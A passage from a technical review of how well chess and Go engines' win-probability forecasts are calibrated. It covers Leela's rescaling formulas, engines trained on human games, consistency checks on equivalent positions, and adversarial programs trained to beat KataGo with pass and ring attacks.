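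The delay is better evidence of an error. If Hassabis is right about move 79, the estimate stayed too high for about eight moves after the position had become bad for Black. AlphaGo's value network had learned from self-play, where such positions may have been rare, and the search may also have missed White's best continuations. Hassabis's posts do not show which of these caused the error.

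## Models that adjust the forecast to human players

Human players convert large advantages less reliably than engines do, and they draw far less often. Developers have tried to allow for this by rescaling an engine's forecast with a formula that depends on the players' ratings, or by training a network on human games to forecast their results directly. Leela Chess Zero has offered such rescaling since version 0.30 in 2023.

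### How Leela Chess Zero rescales a forecast

The rescaling replaces the win, draw and loss probabilities (W, D and L) with two numbers, the advantage mu and the spread s. Imagine that a game ends at mu plus a random error whose typical size is s. A final value above +1 is a win, one below −1 is a loss, and anything in between is a draw. If the error has a logistic distribution, then

W = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − mu) / s))

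L = 1 / (1 + exp((1 + mu) / s))

Stockfish's curve has the same logistic form, but its spread depends only on the material on the board, while each Leela forecast has a spread of its own. Rearranging the two equations gives

a = ln(1/L − 1) = (1 + mu) / s

b = ln(1/W − 1) = (1 − mu) / s

(These are not the a and b of Stockfish's model.) The sum a + b is 2/s and the difference a − b is 2mu/s, so

s = 2 / (a + b)

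mu = (a − b) / (a + b)

Leela Chess Zero's announcement of version 0.30 does not give these formulas, but they fit its convention that an evaluation of +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning, since mu = 1 gives W = 1/2 for any spread. *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*, a post by Ajedrecista on the chess programming forum TalkChess, offers some further support. It quotes an expression from a Lichess blog that is exactly the square of s.

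For a forecast of 0.30 for a win, 0.60 for a draw and 0.10 for a loss, a is 2.20 and b is 0.85, so s is about 0.66 and mu about 0.44. Doubling s while keeping mu fixed simulates less accurate players and changes the probabilities to about 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The side with the advantage now wins some games that strong players would have drawn, but it loses even more of them, so its expected score falls from 0.60 to 0.57.

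A rating difference changes mu instead. Chess programmers call this adjustment contempt because the engine assumes its opponent is weaker. If the favoured side in the example is also the stronger player, raising mu by 0.5 increases that side's chance of winning from 0.40 to 0.49 and its expected score from 0.57 to 0.65.

The squared spread that Ajedrecista quotes suggests that the shift in mu is proportional to s². A given rating difference would then matter most in sharp positions between weak players, where the spread is large. Consistent with this, Naphthalin (2024) notes in *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* that the same rating difference has less effect when the user sets a higher playing strength.

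### Choosing the settings

The user has to enter a reference draw rate, the draw probability that the unadjusted network gives for the starting position. Leela Chess Zero gives this rate as about 58% for T80, BT2 and T1-4000k, the strong networks of 2023. The user also enters a rating, called WDLCalibrationElo, from which the engine estimates how accurately the players will play and how often they will draw. A user who already knows the players' draw rate can enter it directly. The last setting, Contempt, is the rating difference between the players. For a game between a 2500-rated White and a 2300-rated Black, the announcement's instructions give a calibration rating of 2500 and a Contempt of 200. The ratings apply to blitz and rapid games. As a rule of thumb, the user adds 50 points for each doubling of thinking time, or 150 points for a game eight times as long.

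The factor by which to multiply s can be calculated from the draw rates. In an even position, where mu is 0, the draw probability is tanh(1/(2s)). Assuming the starting position is even, a draw rate of 58% corresponds to an s of 0.75. Doubling s to 1.51 lowers the draw rate to 32%, so a user who set a target of 32% would get roughly the result in the worked example above.

A wrong reference value distorts the forecasts. Leela Chess Zero's settings for one tournament list a reference draw rate of 0.64 and a calibration rating of 3600. If a user runs a network with a draw rate of 0.64 but leaves the reference at 0.58, a target draw rate of 32% becomes about 36%.

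The two ratings settings are reasonable in principle, because human draw rates depend on both. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) estimates that, in classical games, draws become more common as the players' average rating rises and less common as the gap between their ratings widens. It also finds that the draw probability rose by 2.4 to 6.0 percentage points after the Covid pandemic, depending on the ratings, so a fixed conversion from ratings to draw rates can go out of date.

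The conversion in version 0.30 had a more serious problem. According to Leela Chess Zero's post about Sadler's videos, the developers had designed its rating model for engine matches that start from nearly decisive openings, and its ratings differ sharply from ordinary ratings below 2800, where almost all human players are rated. A bug also reduced the effect of Contempt for networks with a high draw rate. Version 0.31 fixed the bug, and Leela Chess Zero's *Releases* lists an updated rating model that is closer to ordinary human ratings.

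### Comparing rescaled forecasts with human results

There appears to be no published comparison of Leela's rescaled forecasts with the results of human games, but the formula can be compared with the two human curves from the previous section. With a spread of 1.10, it gives expected scores of 0.59 at +0.50, 0.68 at +1.00 and 0.83 at +2.00, while jk_182's curve for grandmasters gives 0.59, 0.68 and 0.82. A spread of 2.62 reproduces the Lichess curve for players above 2300 even more closely. A single value for the spread can therefore turn engine evaluations into roughly the right expected scores for a group of players.

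The draw rates fit less well. A spread of 2.62 implies that 19% of games from even positions end in a draw, but Park found draws in only 5.5% of games among players rated 1800 or above. The two groups differ in rating and time control, so part of the gap may be real. But a user who set the draw rate to 5.5% would get a spread of about 9, and an advantage of +1.00 would then give an expected score of only 0.53. That is too low even for players well below 2300, if Regan is right that the curve flattens only a little at lower ratings. For online players, Leela's formula probably can't get both the expected score and the draw rate right.

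Users' reports show only that the results look plausible. In *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler describes using the feature to look for opening ideas against an opponent rated 400 points lower. He wanted useful moves, which an engine can suggest without accurate probabilities. For opening preparation, the developers recommend a compromise between realistic and objective evaluation, so the numbers shown with those settings are not meant as forecasts of human results.

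Adjusting the forecast to a player's rating does not weaken the engine's search. Leela Chess Zero's announcement warns that the engine will still find tactical combinations that are beyond players of the chosen rating. In one game discussed in *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games*, a Lichess blog post, the forecast jumped at move 29 when the engine searched 10,000 nodes, but not when it used a single node. The blogger suspects that the raw network had missed a tactic. If both players would also have missed it, the single-node forecast may well have been the better one. The blogger settled on 10,000 nodes as a middle ground, without testing this choice against results.

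### What rescaling cannot correct

Once the settings are fixed, the rescaled forecast depends only on the original W, D and L. Two positions with the same original forecast therefore get the same new one, even if one is much easier for people to win. For example, an engine may give White a 90% chance of winning in two positions, one where White is a queen ahead and one where White has a difficult sacrifice that only strong players would find. Weak players will win the first far more often than the second.

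Park's study of engine-equal openings shows the same limitation in real games. Its rating adjustment is more flexible than Leela's, because it fits a curve to the rating difference and lets the effect vary with rating level and time control. But it deliberately uses no information about the position, so neither it nor any other formula based only on ratings and an even engine forecast could have predicted the skews the study found. Most of these skews are small, so rescaling may still be accurate enough for many purposes.

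Rescaling corrects concept shift to the extent that weaker play affects results equally across positions with the same forecast.

Increasing the spread does not correct the forecast for a fortress that the network evaluates as a win. Suppose that the network gives White 0.95 for a win, 0.04 for a draw and 0.01 for a loss in a position that both engines and humans would always draw. Doubling the spread changes these probabilities to 0.81, 0.10 and 0.09. The expected score falls from 0.97 to 0.86, but the correct value is 0.50. No increase in the spread can lower it to 0.50, because mu is positive and does not change. A large enough Contempt setting in Black's favour could, but it would make the forecasts worse for positions that the network evaluates correctly. The formula gives the same result for a fortress as for an ordinary winning position with the same probabilities.

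### Networks trained on human games

A network trained on human games receives both the board and the players' ratings, so it can learn that some kinds of position are harder for one side to play and that this matters more at a rating of 1500 than at 2500. Training on human positions and human players also removes the two shifts described earlier, provided that the test games come from a similar population.

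Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained Maia-2, a chess network of this type, on 169 million rapid games from Lichess. Maia-2 mainly predicts the move a human would play, but it also has a value head. Its inputs are the position and both players' rating bands, each about 100 points wide. As in AlphaZero, training fits the value head to game results, so its output is an expected score. Games between players of very different strength are rare, so Tang and colleagues sampled them more heavily to let the network learn from them too.

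Maia-2 comes closest to a published calibration test. Tang and colleagues sorted its forecasts into 100 equal ranges and plotted them against the results of the games. They call this a quantile-quantile plot, but it is essentially a reliability diagram. They do not report a calibration error, which games they used, or whether those games were separate from the training data. The plot also combines players of all ratings, so opposite errors for weak and strong players could cancel out.

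*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a model trained on 91 million Lichess blitz games. Allie also forecasts results from the position and both players' ratings. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues measured how strongly its forecasts correlate with results at each stage of the game. Allie did about as well as Stockfish searching a million nodes, and sometimes better. They suggest this may be because Allie is given the players' ratings and Stockfish is not. Correlation does not test calibration, though, because it would be exactly the same if every forecast moved halfway towards 0.5, so that 0.9 became 0.7 and 0.1 became 0.3.

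Zhang and colleagues also report "remarkable skill calibration", but they use the term for playing strength. They compared Allie's performance rating with the average rating of its opponents in each group, using 7,483 online games. The average gap was 49 points when Allie adjusted its search to the time a human would probably spend on the move. This makes Allie a well-matched opponent, but it does not show that a side with a forecast of 70% scores 70%.

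The latest of these models is Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues describe in *Chessformer* (2026). It was trained on Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025, and it gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Maia-3 represents a rating as a mixture of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000. A rating of 1500, for example, is 70% of the first vector and 30% of the second. Changing the rating moves this input along a straight line while the network's weights stay fixed, as *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes. An experimenter can therefore keep the position the same and see how the forecast changes with the players' ratings.

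Monroe and colleagues tested the forecasts of several small versions on 884,049 positions from 2022, which predates the training data. The version with 5 million parameters had a loss of 0.736 and predicted the correct result for 62.8% of positions. If the loss is ordinary log loss and 5% of the games were draws, a constant forecast would have scored about 0.86, so the network's forecasts clearly contain useful information about who will win. Some of that information comes from the players' ratings.

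Their comparison of designs also shows that models with the same accuracy can differ in the quality of their probabilities. A version with 3 million parameters and a larger one with a simpler encoding of the board both predicted 62.6% of results correctly, but their losses were 0.739 and 0.754. The smaller network's probabilities were better on average, either because they were better calibrated or because they separated likely wins from likely losses more clearly. A reliability diagram would help distinguish these explanations, but Monroe and colleagues do not include one. The accuracy figures are also less certain than their margin of 0.1 percentage points suggests. The test positions come from about 18,000 games, and if positions from the same game were completely dependent, the margin would be about 0.7 points.

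The Go engine KataGo has had a network trained on human games since July 2024. According to KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, the network predicts the moves of players of different ranks and from different periods. The example settings imitate a 5-kyu player, a middling amateur. In the announcement's pictures, the network predicts that a 20-kyu beginner will follow the opponent's last move and that a 9-dan player, near the top of the amateur scale, will find the weak point in the opponent's position. These few examples, from a less-trained version of the network, make the move predictions look plausible but do not test any winrates.

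An experienced user can run the human-trained network in place of KataGo's ordinary one. KataGo's search requires a value for each position, so the network must also produce a winrate. If its value head learned from the same human games, this winrate should be a forecast for players of the chosen rank. The missing reliability diagrams for Go could be drawn from such forecasts, but KataGo's announcement reports no calibration test. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, which has entries up to September 2025, lists no newer human-trained network.

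All these networks can still misjudge positions. The KataGo announcement compares its network's move predictions to a strong player's first instinct, without reading ahead, and says they are less accurate for high-ranked players. The value head is likewise less accurate when the result depends on a long sequence of moves.

The forecasts also depend on the players and time controls in the training data. Tang and colleagues used only rapid games because the same Lichess rating means different strengths at different time controls. A player rated 1800 in rapid is much weaker than one rated 1800 in blitz. They also put everyone rated 2000 or above into a single band, so Maia-2 gives the same forecast for two grandmasters as for two strong club players. Maia-3 has no such limit on its rating input, but it was trained on blitz games, so its forecasts could be wrong for classical games, in which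 players have hours to find the best moves.

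## Evidence from equivalent positions that should score alike

If an engine gives the side to move a 70% chance of winning in one position and a 40% chance in an equivalent one, at least one of the forecasts is wrong. A tester can see this without knowing the true chance or playing any games, so the method also works in the middlegame, where there are far too many pieces for tablebases.

The disagreement also sets a minimum for the error. If both positions have the same true chance v, and the forecasts are p₁ and p₂, then

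|p₁ − v| + |p₂ − v| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|.

If an engine forecasts 0.7 and 0.4 for two equivalent positions, the two errors add up to at least 0.3, so at least one of them is 0.15 or more. The errors may be much larger. If the true value v is 0.1, the forecasts are off by 0.6 and 0.3, but the tester still sees a difference of only 0.3.

All this requires v to be the same for both positions, which can depend on who plays. Any exact symmetry of the rules guarantees it under perfect play. In self-play it can fail, because a network that evaluates a mirrored position differently may also play it differently and win less often. Forced moves are the safest case, because when a player has only one legal move, the same games follow from the positions before and after it, whoever plays.

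### Four checks on Leela Chess Zero

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested whether Leela Chess Zero, at 400 nodes per position, evaluates equivalent positions alike. Their forced-move check compares the engine's evaluations before and after the only legal move. The recommended-move check does the same for the engine's top choice of move. The mirrored-position check swaps White's and Black's setups and the side to move. The last check rotates or reflects the board, which gives an equivalent position if there are no pawns and castling is not possible.

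Castling makes the left and right sides of a chessboard different. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which tests language models on chess positions, reflects boards from left to right. This puts the kings on a file from which they cannot castle, so the software had to remove castling rights in 349 of 500 pairs. The two positions in each of those 349 pairs have different legal moves, so a difference in score does not prove an error.

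Fluri and colleagues used 400,000 middlegame positions from human master games for three of the checks. The check on rotated boards required positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 random ones with eight pieces each. For each of these positions, they measured the largest difference between its evaluation and those of its transformed versions. Their scale runs from −1 to 1, so a difference of 0.5 in the table is 0.25 in expected score.

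| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Mirrored position | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large failures are rare. The 0.03% for recommended moves is about 120 positions out of 400,000. The failure rate is highest for rotated boards, partly because comparing several versions of a board gives more chances to find a discrepancy than comparing two, and partly because random pawnless positions are unlike most of Leela's training positions.

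Leela's excellent result for mirrored positions is weak evidence that its forecasts are accurate. Like AlphaZero, Leela turns the board so that the side to move is always at the bottom. The network therefore gets almost the same input for both positions and would pass this check even if its forecasts were badly wrong.

Some of the small differences for forced moves come from how the tree search averages values. Fluri and colleagues defined the score of a position as the search value of its best move. Before a forced move, this value averages over all the opponent's replies that the search tried, while after the move it is the value of the best reply alone.

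In the most striking failure, from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allows White to go for checkmate. Fluri and colleagues calculate the chance of winning as (q + 1 − d)/2, where q is the score and d is the probability of a draw. A 68% chance therefore means that q was at least 0.36. If the search after the move found the mate, q fell to about −1, a drop of at least 1.36. Fewer than 0.01% of recommended moves changed the evaluation by more than 1.

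The 68% for Black was far too high as a forecast of self-play at 400 nodes per move, because Black would play the rook move and White would very probably win. The position may have been good for Black under perfect play, in which case Leela's only error was in evaluating the rook move.

### More search, and a search for failures

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search:

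| Nodes | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

The first hundred nodes of search greatly reduce large failures. Progress then slows, and an eightfold increase from 400 nodes to 3,200 reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. If the trend continued, reducing the smallest failures to a tenth would take about 80 times as much search. The single-node figures overstate how bad the raw estimate is, because the engine recommends a move without any search, and that move may be a blunder even if the value head judged the position correctly.

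Random sampling is inefficient for finding rare failures, so Fluri and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 random pawnless boards and measures how much Leela's evaluation of each changes after a 180-degree rotation. The boards with the largest changes are the most likely to survive. The algorithm then swaps pieces between pairs of survivors, makes small random changes such as moving one piece, and repeats the process for up to 20 generations before starting over. Each run examined 50,000 boards at 1,600 nodes.

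The first run of the genetic search found differences over 0.75 on 0.09% of boards, nine times the 0.01% from random sampling. A second run reached 0.2%. These ratios are imprecise because 0.01% of 50,000 is only about five boards. Differences over 0.05 were less common in the genetic search (8.9%) than in random sampling (15.0%), perhaps because the search tested only a single rotation. The runs show that boards similar to one with a severe failure often have severe failures too, but they don't measure how common such boards are, because the algorithm selects for failures.

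### Later tests on Stockfish

The same checks found many more large failures in Stockfish 15.1 than in Leela. Fluri and colleagues gave Stockfish 81,000 nodes per position, which made it about as strong as Leela with 400 nodes. Differences over 0.5 appeared in 0.9% of mirrored positions for Stockfish, compared with less than 0.01% for Leela.

Much of this comes from converting Stockfish's scores into probabilities. On the September 2026 curve, evaluations of +0.75 and +1.25 correspond to expected scores of about 0.61 and 0.89. A half-pawn disagreement in this range therefore becomes a difference of 0.55 on the scale from −1 to 1, while one between +2.50 and +3.00 makes almost no difference.

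Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish with its older, handwritten evaluation function, which needed about 4.1 million nodes to match Leela's strength. With that many nodes, it was more consistent than the neural-network version in most checks. With only 81,000 nodes, it was about as inconsistent as that version, or worse, and far worse on rotated boards. They take this as slight evidence that the amount of search affects consistency more than the quality of the evaluation function.

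In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier study that had found many inconsistencies in Stockfish 15. That study searched only ten single moves deep, on a set that included random positions, endgames and checkmate problems. They got the same results under the same conditions. With deeper searches and positions from real games, the inconsistencies became much less frequent, and for each position they found a depth beyond which the scores agreed.

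That depth can be large. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish 15 showed +0.66 at depth 20. With the colours exchanged, it should have shown −0.66, but it showed −2.17. On the scale that Stockfish used in April 2022, these evaluations correspond to expected scores of roughly 0.54 and 0.98 for the side with the advantage, so Stockfish rated the same position as close to a draw in one version and almost won in the other.

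Martin and colleagues traced most of these differences to the order in which Stockfish examines moves. Mirroring the board changes that order, and so changes which lines the search cuts short. They call this a feature rather than a bug, which is fair from a developer's point of view because cutting lines short makes the search fast. But at least one of the two evaluations a player could see at depth 20 is still badly wrong.

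Fluri and colleagues used a T80 network, one of Leela's strong networks of 2023, and nobody appears to have published the same checks on a later Leela network.

### Go positions with extra stones

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for inconsistencies in Go agents by adding one or two meaningless stones to a position. A stone is meaningless if placing it is worth no more than passing, as is usually the case in territory one player has already secured. The side to move stays the same, so the winning chance should hardly change.

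No rule of Go guarantees that an altered position is equivalent to the original, so Lan and colleagues checked with KataGo, using 800 simulations. They required its estimates for the two positions to be within 0.1 of each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also made KataGo consider, in the altered position, the move it had chosen in the original. They counted a failure when the tested engine's estimate was within 0.15 of KataGo's on the original position but differed from it by at least 0.5 on the altered one.

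KataGo's raw estimate failed in this way in every game Lan and colleagues tried, but a game counted if just one of roughly 600,000 altered positions produced a failure. The search evaluated about 6,000 positions per game on average. The raw network is therefore usually right about such positions, but its rare, very large errors are easy to find. In 62% of games, they found an error of 0.9 or more.

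Failures were harder to find when the engine used search. On 19 self-play games of AlphaGo Zero, the success rate of finding them fell from 100% without search to 89% with 25 simulations and 58% with 50. Lan and colleagues give no success rates for larger searches, but in one of their examples an engine with 100 simulations still chooses a losing move. By design, KataGo with 800 simulations gives similar estimates for both positions in every example, so these failures cannot be evidence against KataGo at that setting.

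The stronger engine was not more consistent. KataGo wins more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero when both use 800 simulations, but its raw estimate had errors of at least 0.7 in 94% of games, compared with 84% for Leela Zero.

Three amateurs, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan, looked at 100 of the examples and quickly agreed in 90% of cases that the extra stones were meaningless. After more thought and some discussion, they agreed about the rest too.

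Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the board, so the input implies that KataGo has just wasted a move. They add that an opponent who could force KataGo to make such a move would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

A reply to Hoffmann in the 2025 TalkChess thread *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0* quotes KataGo's author, David Wu, on why the recent moves matter. In self-play, a search much stronger than the raw network chose those moves, so they are evidence of what good play looks like in the position. A network that learns to rely on this evidence predicts better along the lines that strong players would follow. It may predict worse after a blunder, but errors there usually matter less, because the search only has to establish that the blunder was bad.

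Lan and colleagues found some evidence that move order is part of the problem. When they averaged the policy head's output over two versions of the history with different last moves, the share of games in which one extra stone led the raw network to a losing move fell from 84% to 58%. With two extra stones, it fell only from 100% to 89%, so the history does not explain the whole problem. They did not try averaging the value head's output.

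The objection is convincing for self-play, where such positions hardly ever occur, so these errors can have almost no effect on calibration. It is weaker when players use KataGo to review their own games, because beginners often waste moves in settled territory and a quick scan of a whole game may use only a few visits per position.

### Inconsistent forecasts can still be calibrated

Fluri and colleagues suggest that Stockfish's large inconsistencies are evidence that its win probabilities are not calibrated. This does not follow. Suppose that a test contains 1,000 pairs of equivalent positions. In half of the pairs the true chance of winning is 0.8, and in the other half it is 0.4. For each pair, the engine gets one position exactly right and gives the other 0.6:

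| Forecast | Positions | True chances | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 500 | all 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | half 0.8, half 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 500 | all 0.4 | 0.4 |

The engine's win probabilities differ by 0.2 within every pair, yet it is perfectly calibrated. The errors reduce its resolution, because it gives good and bad positions in the middle group the same probability. Its Brier score is 0.02 worse than that of an engine that gave every position its true chance of winning.

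If the two forecasts in a pair differ by d, their average squared error is at least d²/4. In the example this minimum is 0.01, half the actual error. For Leela's recommended moves at 400 nodes, the published percentages imply a minimum of about 0.00005 across all positions. The real error could be far larger, but the inconsistencies alone do not show that Leela's forecasts are poor on average.

Consistent forecasts can still be wrong. An engine that gives every position 50% passes all of Fluri and colleagues' checks. A Go engine can achieve perfect symmetry by averaging its network's output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo averages its policy head over symmetries by default. Doing the same with the value head would remove the disagreement between rotated boards, but not any error they all share. If a chess network scores a fortress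 as a win, it will probably do the same when the fortress is on the other side of the board.

Disagreement between equivalent positions is still a useful warning sign. Grupen and colleagues used it to choose extra training positions in games with known values. For each position, they compared the value head's forecasts for rotated, reflected and colour-swapped versions, and added the version whose forecast differed most from the original's. They also had the agent choose some of its training moves with the value head. With both changes, the share of Tic-Tac-Toe positions with an error above 3 fell from roughly 4% to 0.6%, and the average generalisation error fell from 1.44 to 0.64. Each change also reduced the errors on its own, but by less than the two together.

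A tester could use the same signal to look for miscalibration in chess. The difference between Leela's evaluations before and after its recommended move is known before the game continues, so the tester can legitimately use it to divide a test set. After playing out the positions, the tester would draw one reliability diagram for those where the two evaluations agree and another for those where they differ widely. If the curve in the second diagram were much further from the diagonal, users could take a large difference as a reason to distrust the forecast.

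## Evidence from games against adversarial opponents

Wang and colleagues objected to positions with meaningless extra stones because nobody can force KataGo to waste a move in a real game. In their own experiments, they looked for errors that an opponent can cause by playing legal moves. They trained programs whose only goal was to beat one fixed version of KataGo. In many of the resulting games, KataGo lost after estimating its chance of winning at more than 99%.

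### Training an opponent for one engine

An adversary learns much as KataGo does, except that it trains by playing against KataGo, whose network stays fixed, instead of a copy of itself. It trains only on positions where the adversary is to move, because its task is to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

In self-play, an engine's search can predict the opponent's replies with the engine's own network, because the opponent is a copy. An adversary's own network would predict KataGo's replies badly, so at KataGo's turns the adversary's search draws a move from KataGo's policy head. This requires running KataGo's network on any position, but not access to its weights. The method is accurate when KataGo plays without search, but only approximate when it searches. A slower version runs a complete KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns.

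An adversary network with random weights would lose almost every game to a strong engine, so Wang and colleagues first trained theirs against early, weak versions of KataGo and switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary won more than half of its games. For their second adversary, they also raised KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move. The final target was the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time. They estimate that this network plays like a weak professional without search and is better than any human when it uses more than about 128 visits per move.

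The first adversary trained on about 92,000 games and used 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo did. The second trained on about a million games and used 14%, mostly because KataGo's long searches made the later games require more computation.

### The pass attack

The first adversary takes one corner of the board, leaves the rest to KataGo, and scatters weak stones across KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes instead, and the adversary ends the game by passing too. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, an empty region counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. The scattered stones therefore prevent most of KataGo's territory from counting, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

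Wang and colleagues examined 250 games in which KataGo played without search. In every game, KataGo's value head gave it a winning chance above 99.5% after its last move. KataGo lost the 247 games in which that move was a pass and won the other three (1.2%).

The engine's forecast win probability exceeded its actual win rate by at least 0.995 − 0.012 = 0.983, out of a possible 1. A calibrated engine with these forecasts would have lost about one of the 250 games. Each lost game adds at least −ln 0.005, or about 5.3, to the total log loss, whereas a 50% forecast would have added 0.69.

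KataGo's score forecast was just as far off. One move before losing by an average of 86.3 points, it forecast an average win of 134.5 points. The paper also reports a mean squared error of 49,742 for KataGo and 3.18 for the adversary, without giving the units. The errors appear to be measured in points, since a squared error in probability cannot exceed 1 and the squared difference between +134.5 and −86.3 is about 48,750. Most of the remainder comes from variation in KataGo's forecasts between games (standard deviation 27.9 points). If the units are points, the adversary's typical error was less than two points.

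| | KataGo | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of its own winning chance | over 99.5% | 98.6% |
| Games won | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| Typical error in the forecast margin | about 223 points | about 1.8 points |

The adversary made its forecast at its second-to-last move, before KataGo had passed, so the forecast depended on a mistake KataGo had not yet made. One matching average does not fully test calibration, and the adversary had trained on games of this kind. However, its accuracy rules out the explanation that these positions are too difficult for a neural network to evaluate. The adversary's network uses about a fiftieth of the computation per position that KataGo's does.

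Wang and colleagues suggest that KataGo's forecast is so wrong because the games look very different from its self-play games, which would be a case of covariate shift. Their next experiment shows that the forecast's accuracy also depends on who finishes the game. They changed KataGo so that it could pass only when every remaining legal move was inside territory the opponent could never take. This version won all 1,600 of its games against the same adversary.

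The new rule barely changes KataGo's play until the point where it would otherwise have passed too early. A forecast above 99.5% shortly before that point is therefore about right for the version with the rule and almost completely wrong for the version without it, although both use the same network. Once KataGo has passed, the forecast is wrong against any opponent that checks the result of passing in reply. A small amount of search is enough for that check, which is why KataGo stops passing too early when it searches.

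The rule can also turn a won position into a lost one. In a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whichever player moves there first loses stones. Wang and colleagues show a position with a seki in which Black is ahead and has no useful moves left. Ordinary KataGo, playing Black with 128 visits, passes and wins by 8.5 points. The version with the rule has to play in the seki, and White can then win by 25.5 points. The correct win probability for the position therefore depends on which version is playing.

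An untrained program could sometimes beat KataGo when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues also tested simple programs, including one that played random legal moves but passed if KataGo had just passed and a second pass would win. A KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training lost every game to this program when playing without search, but only occasional games when using at least four visits per move.

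### The dispute over scoring

Many Go players objected that KataGo had really won the games it lost by passing. Human players remove dead stones before scoring, and if they disagree about a stone, they play on to settle it. Either way, the adversary's scattered stones would be removed and KataGo would win by a large margin. *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, concedes that KataGo's high estimate of its chance of winning is right "in a way", because capturing the stones would be simple.

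Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on and was set to use. KataGo's optional features for games against people, such as passing early when the result looks settled, were off. KataGo trained on a mixture of rules, and its network receives the current rules as input, so in principle it can learn when an early pass is dangerous. The rules in the experiment automatically remove dead stones only from areas surrounded by groups that the opponent could not capture even with unlimited moves in a row. In the lost games, KataGo had not yet made its area that secure.

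The reply is convincing on calibration, because a forecast has to match results under the rules given to the network, and here it did not. But KataGo may have had little practice with these exact rules. Although no other rule set was more common in training, KataGo's author put the share of these rules at only "a few %", or 10% to 20% including variants that differ in ways irrelevant to passing. The objection also limits the result's practical importance. Someone using KataGo to review a game between two people would count the same position as a win, so a forecast of 99.5% would be reasonable.

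During the dispute, Tony Wang, the paper's first author, wrote that the team was working on attacks that did not depend on a technicality. That work led to the second adversary.

### A ring of stones

The second adversary got past the passing rule by exploiting a different weakness, in how KataGo evaluates groups that form a ring. It won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 973 of 1,000 against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human player. KataGo played these games without the passing rule, so the attack does not depend on a side effect of that rule.

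In *Game analysis*, another page on the project's website, Kellin Pelrine, a 6-dan amateur on the team, analyzes one game move by move. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and the passing rule switched on. The adversary played White with 600 visits per move.

The adversary opened badly, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%. A strong human player in KataGo's position would also have had the advantage. At move 20 the adversary began to build a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. KataGo's stones gradually surrounded this group, which was dead by normal standards. From move 74 the adversary used the dead stones as the inner part of a trap. KataGo's stones joined into a single ring-shaped group around them, and the adversary surrounded the ring from the outside over more than 100 moves.

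At move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a large margin. Pelrine judges that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found a move to save it. KataGo played elsewhere and could then no longer prevent the capture. The game continued for another 109 moves, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

KataGo's author, David Wu, hypothesizes that the error arises because the network counts the same liberties more than once when a group forms a ring. A group's safety depends partly on its liberties, and the network has to combine information about them from along the whole group. In a ring, this information may travel round and back to where it started. The network would then judge the group to be very safe however few liberties it had.

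To test the role of the ring, Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone in a position from a real game, which broke the ring. The change affected the score by at most one point and left the best moves and the safety of every group the same, but the evaluations of many KataGo networks changed dramatically. Inside the network, the difference was concentrated in a few of the 256 channels of one layer. The same channels stood out in an artificial position and in one where the ring was safe, but not when the ring was already broken and the changed stone was irrelevant. The error is therefore associated with a feature that a tester can see on the board before the result is known, and does not just reflect a selection of games that KataGo happened to lose.

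KataGo's few wins against this adversary are not good evidence that it detected the threat. Pelrine examined ten of them, and in each the adversary had built a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four games the adversary could have captured the ring but failed to. In the other six KataGo broke through the surrounding stones, usually with moves that also made sense for finishing a game it was already winning. A very early KataGo network also survived some attacks, apparently because it played many unnecessary defensive moves. In such games, a 99% win forecast comes true even though the network has misjudged the ring.

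### KataGo's forecasts during the attack

KataGo's estimate of its own win probability typically stays above 99% for most of a game against the second adversary. The estimate then drops sharply, often one move before KataGo loses the ring. The adversary's own estimates change much more slowly and are less confident.

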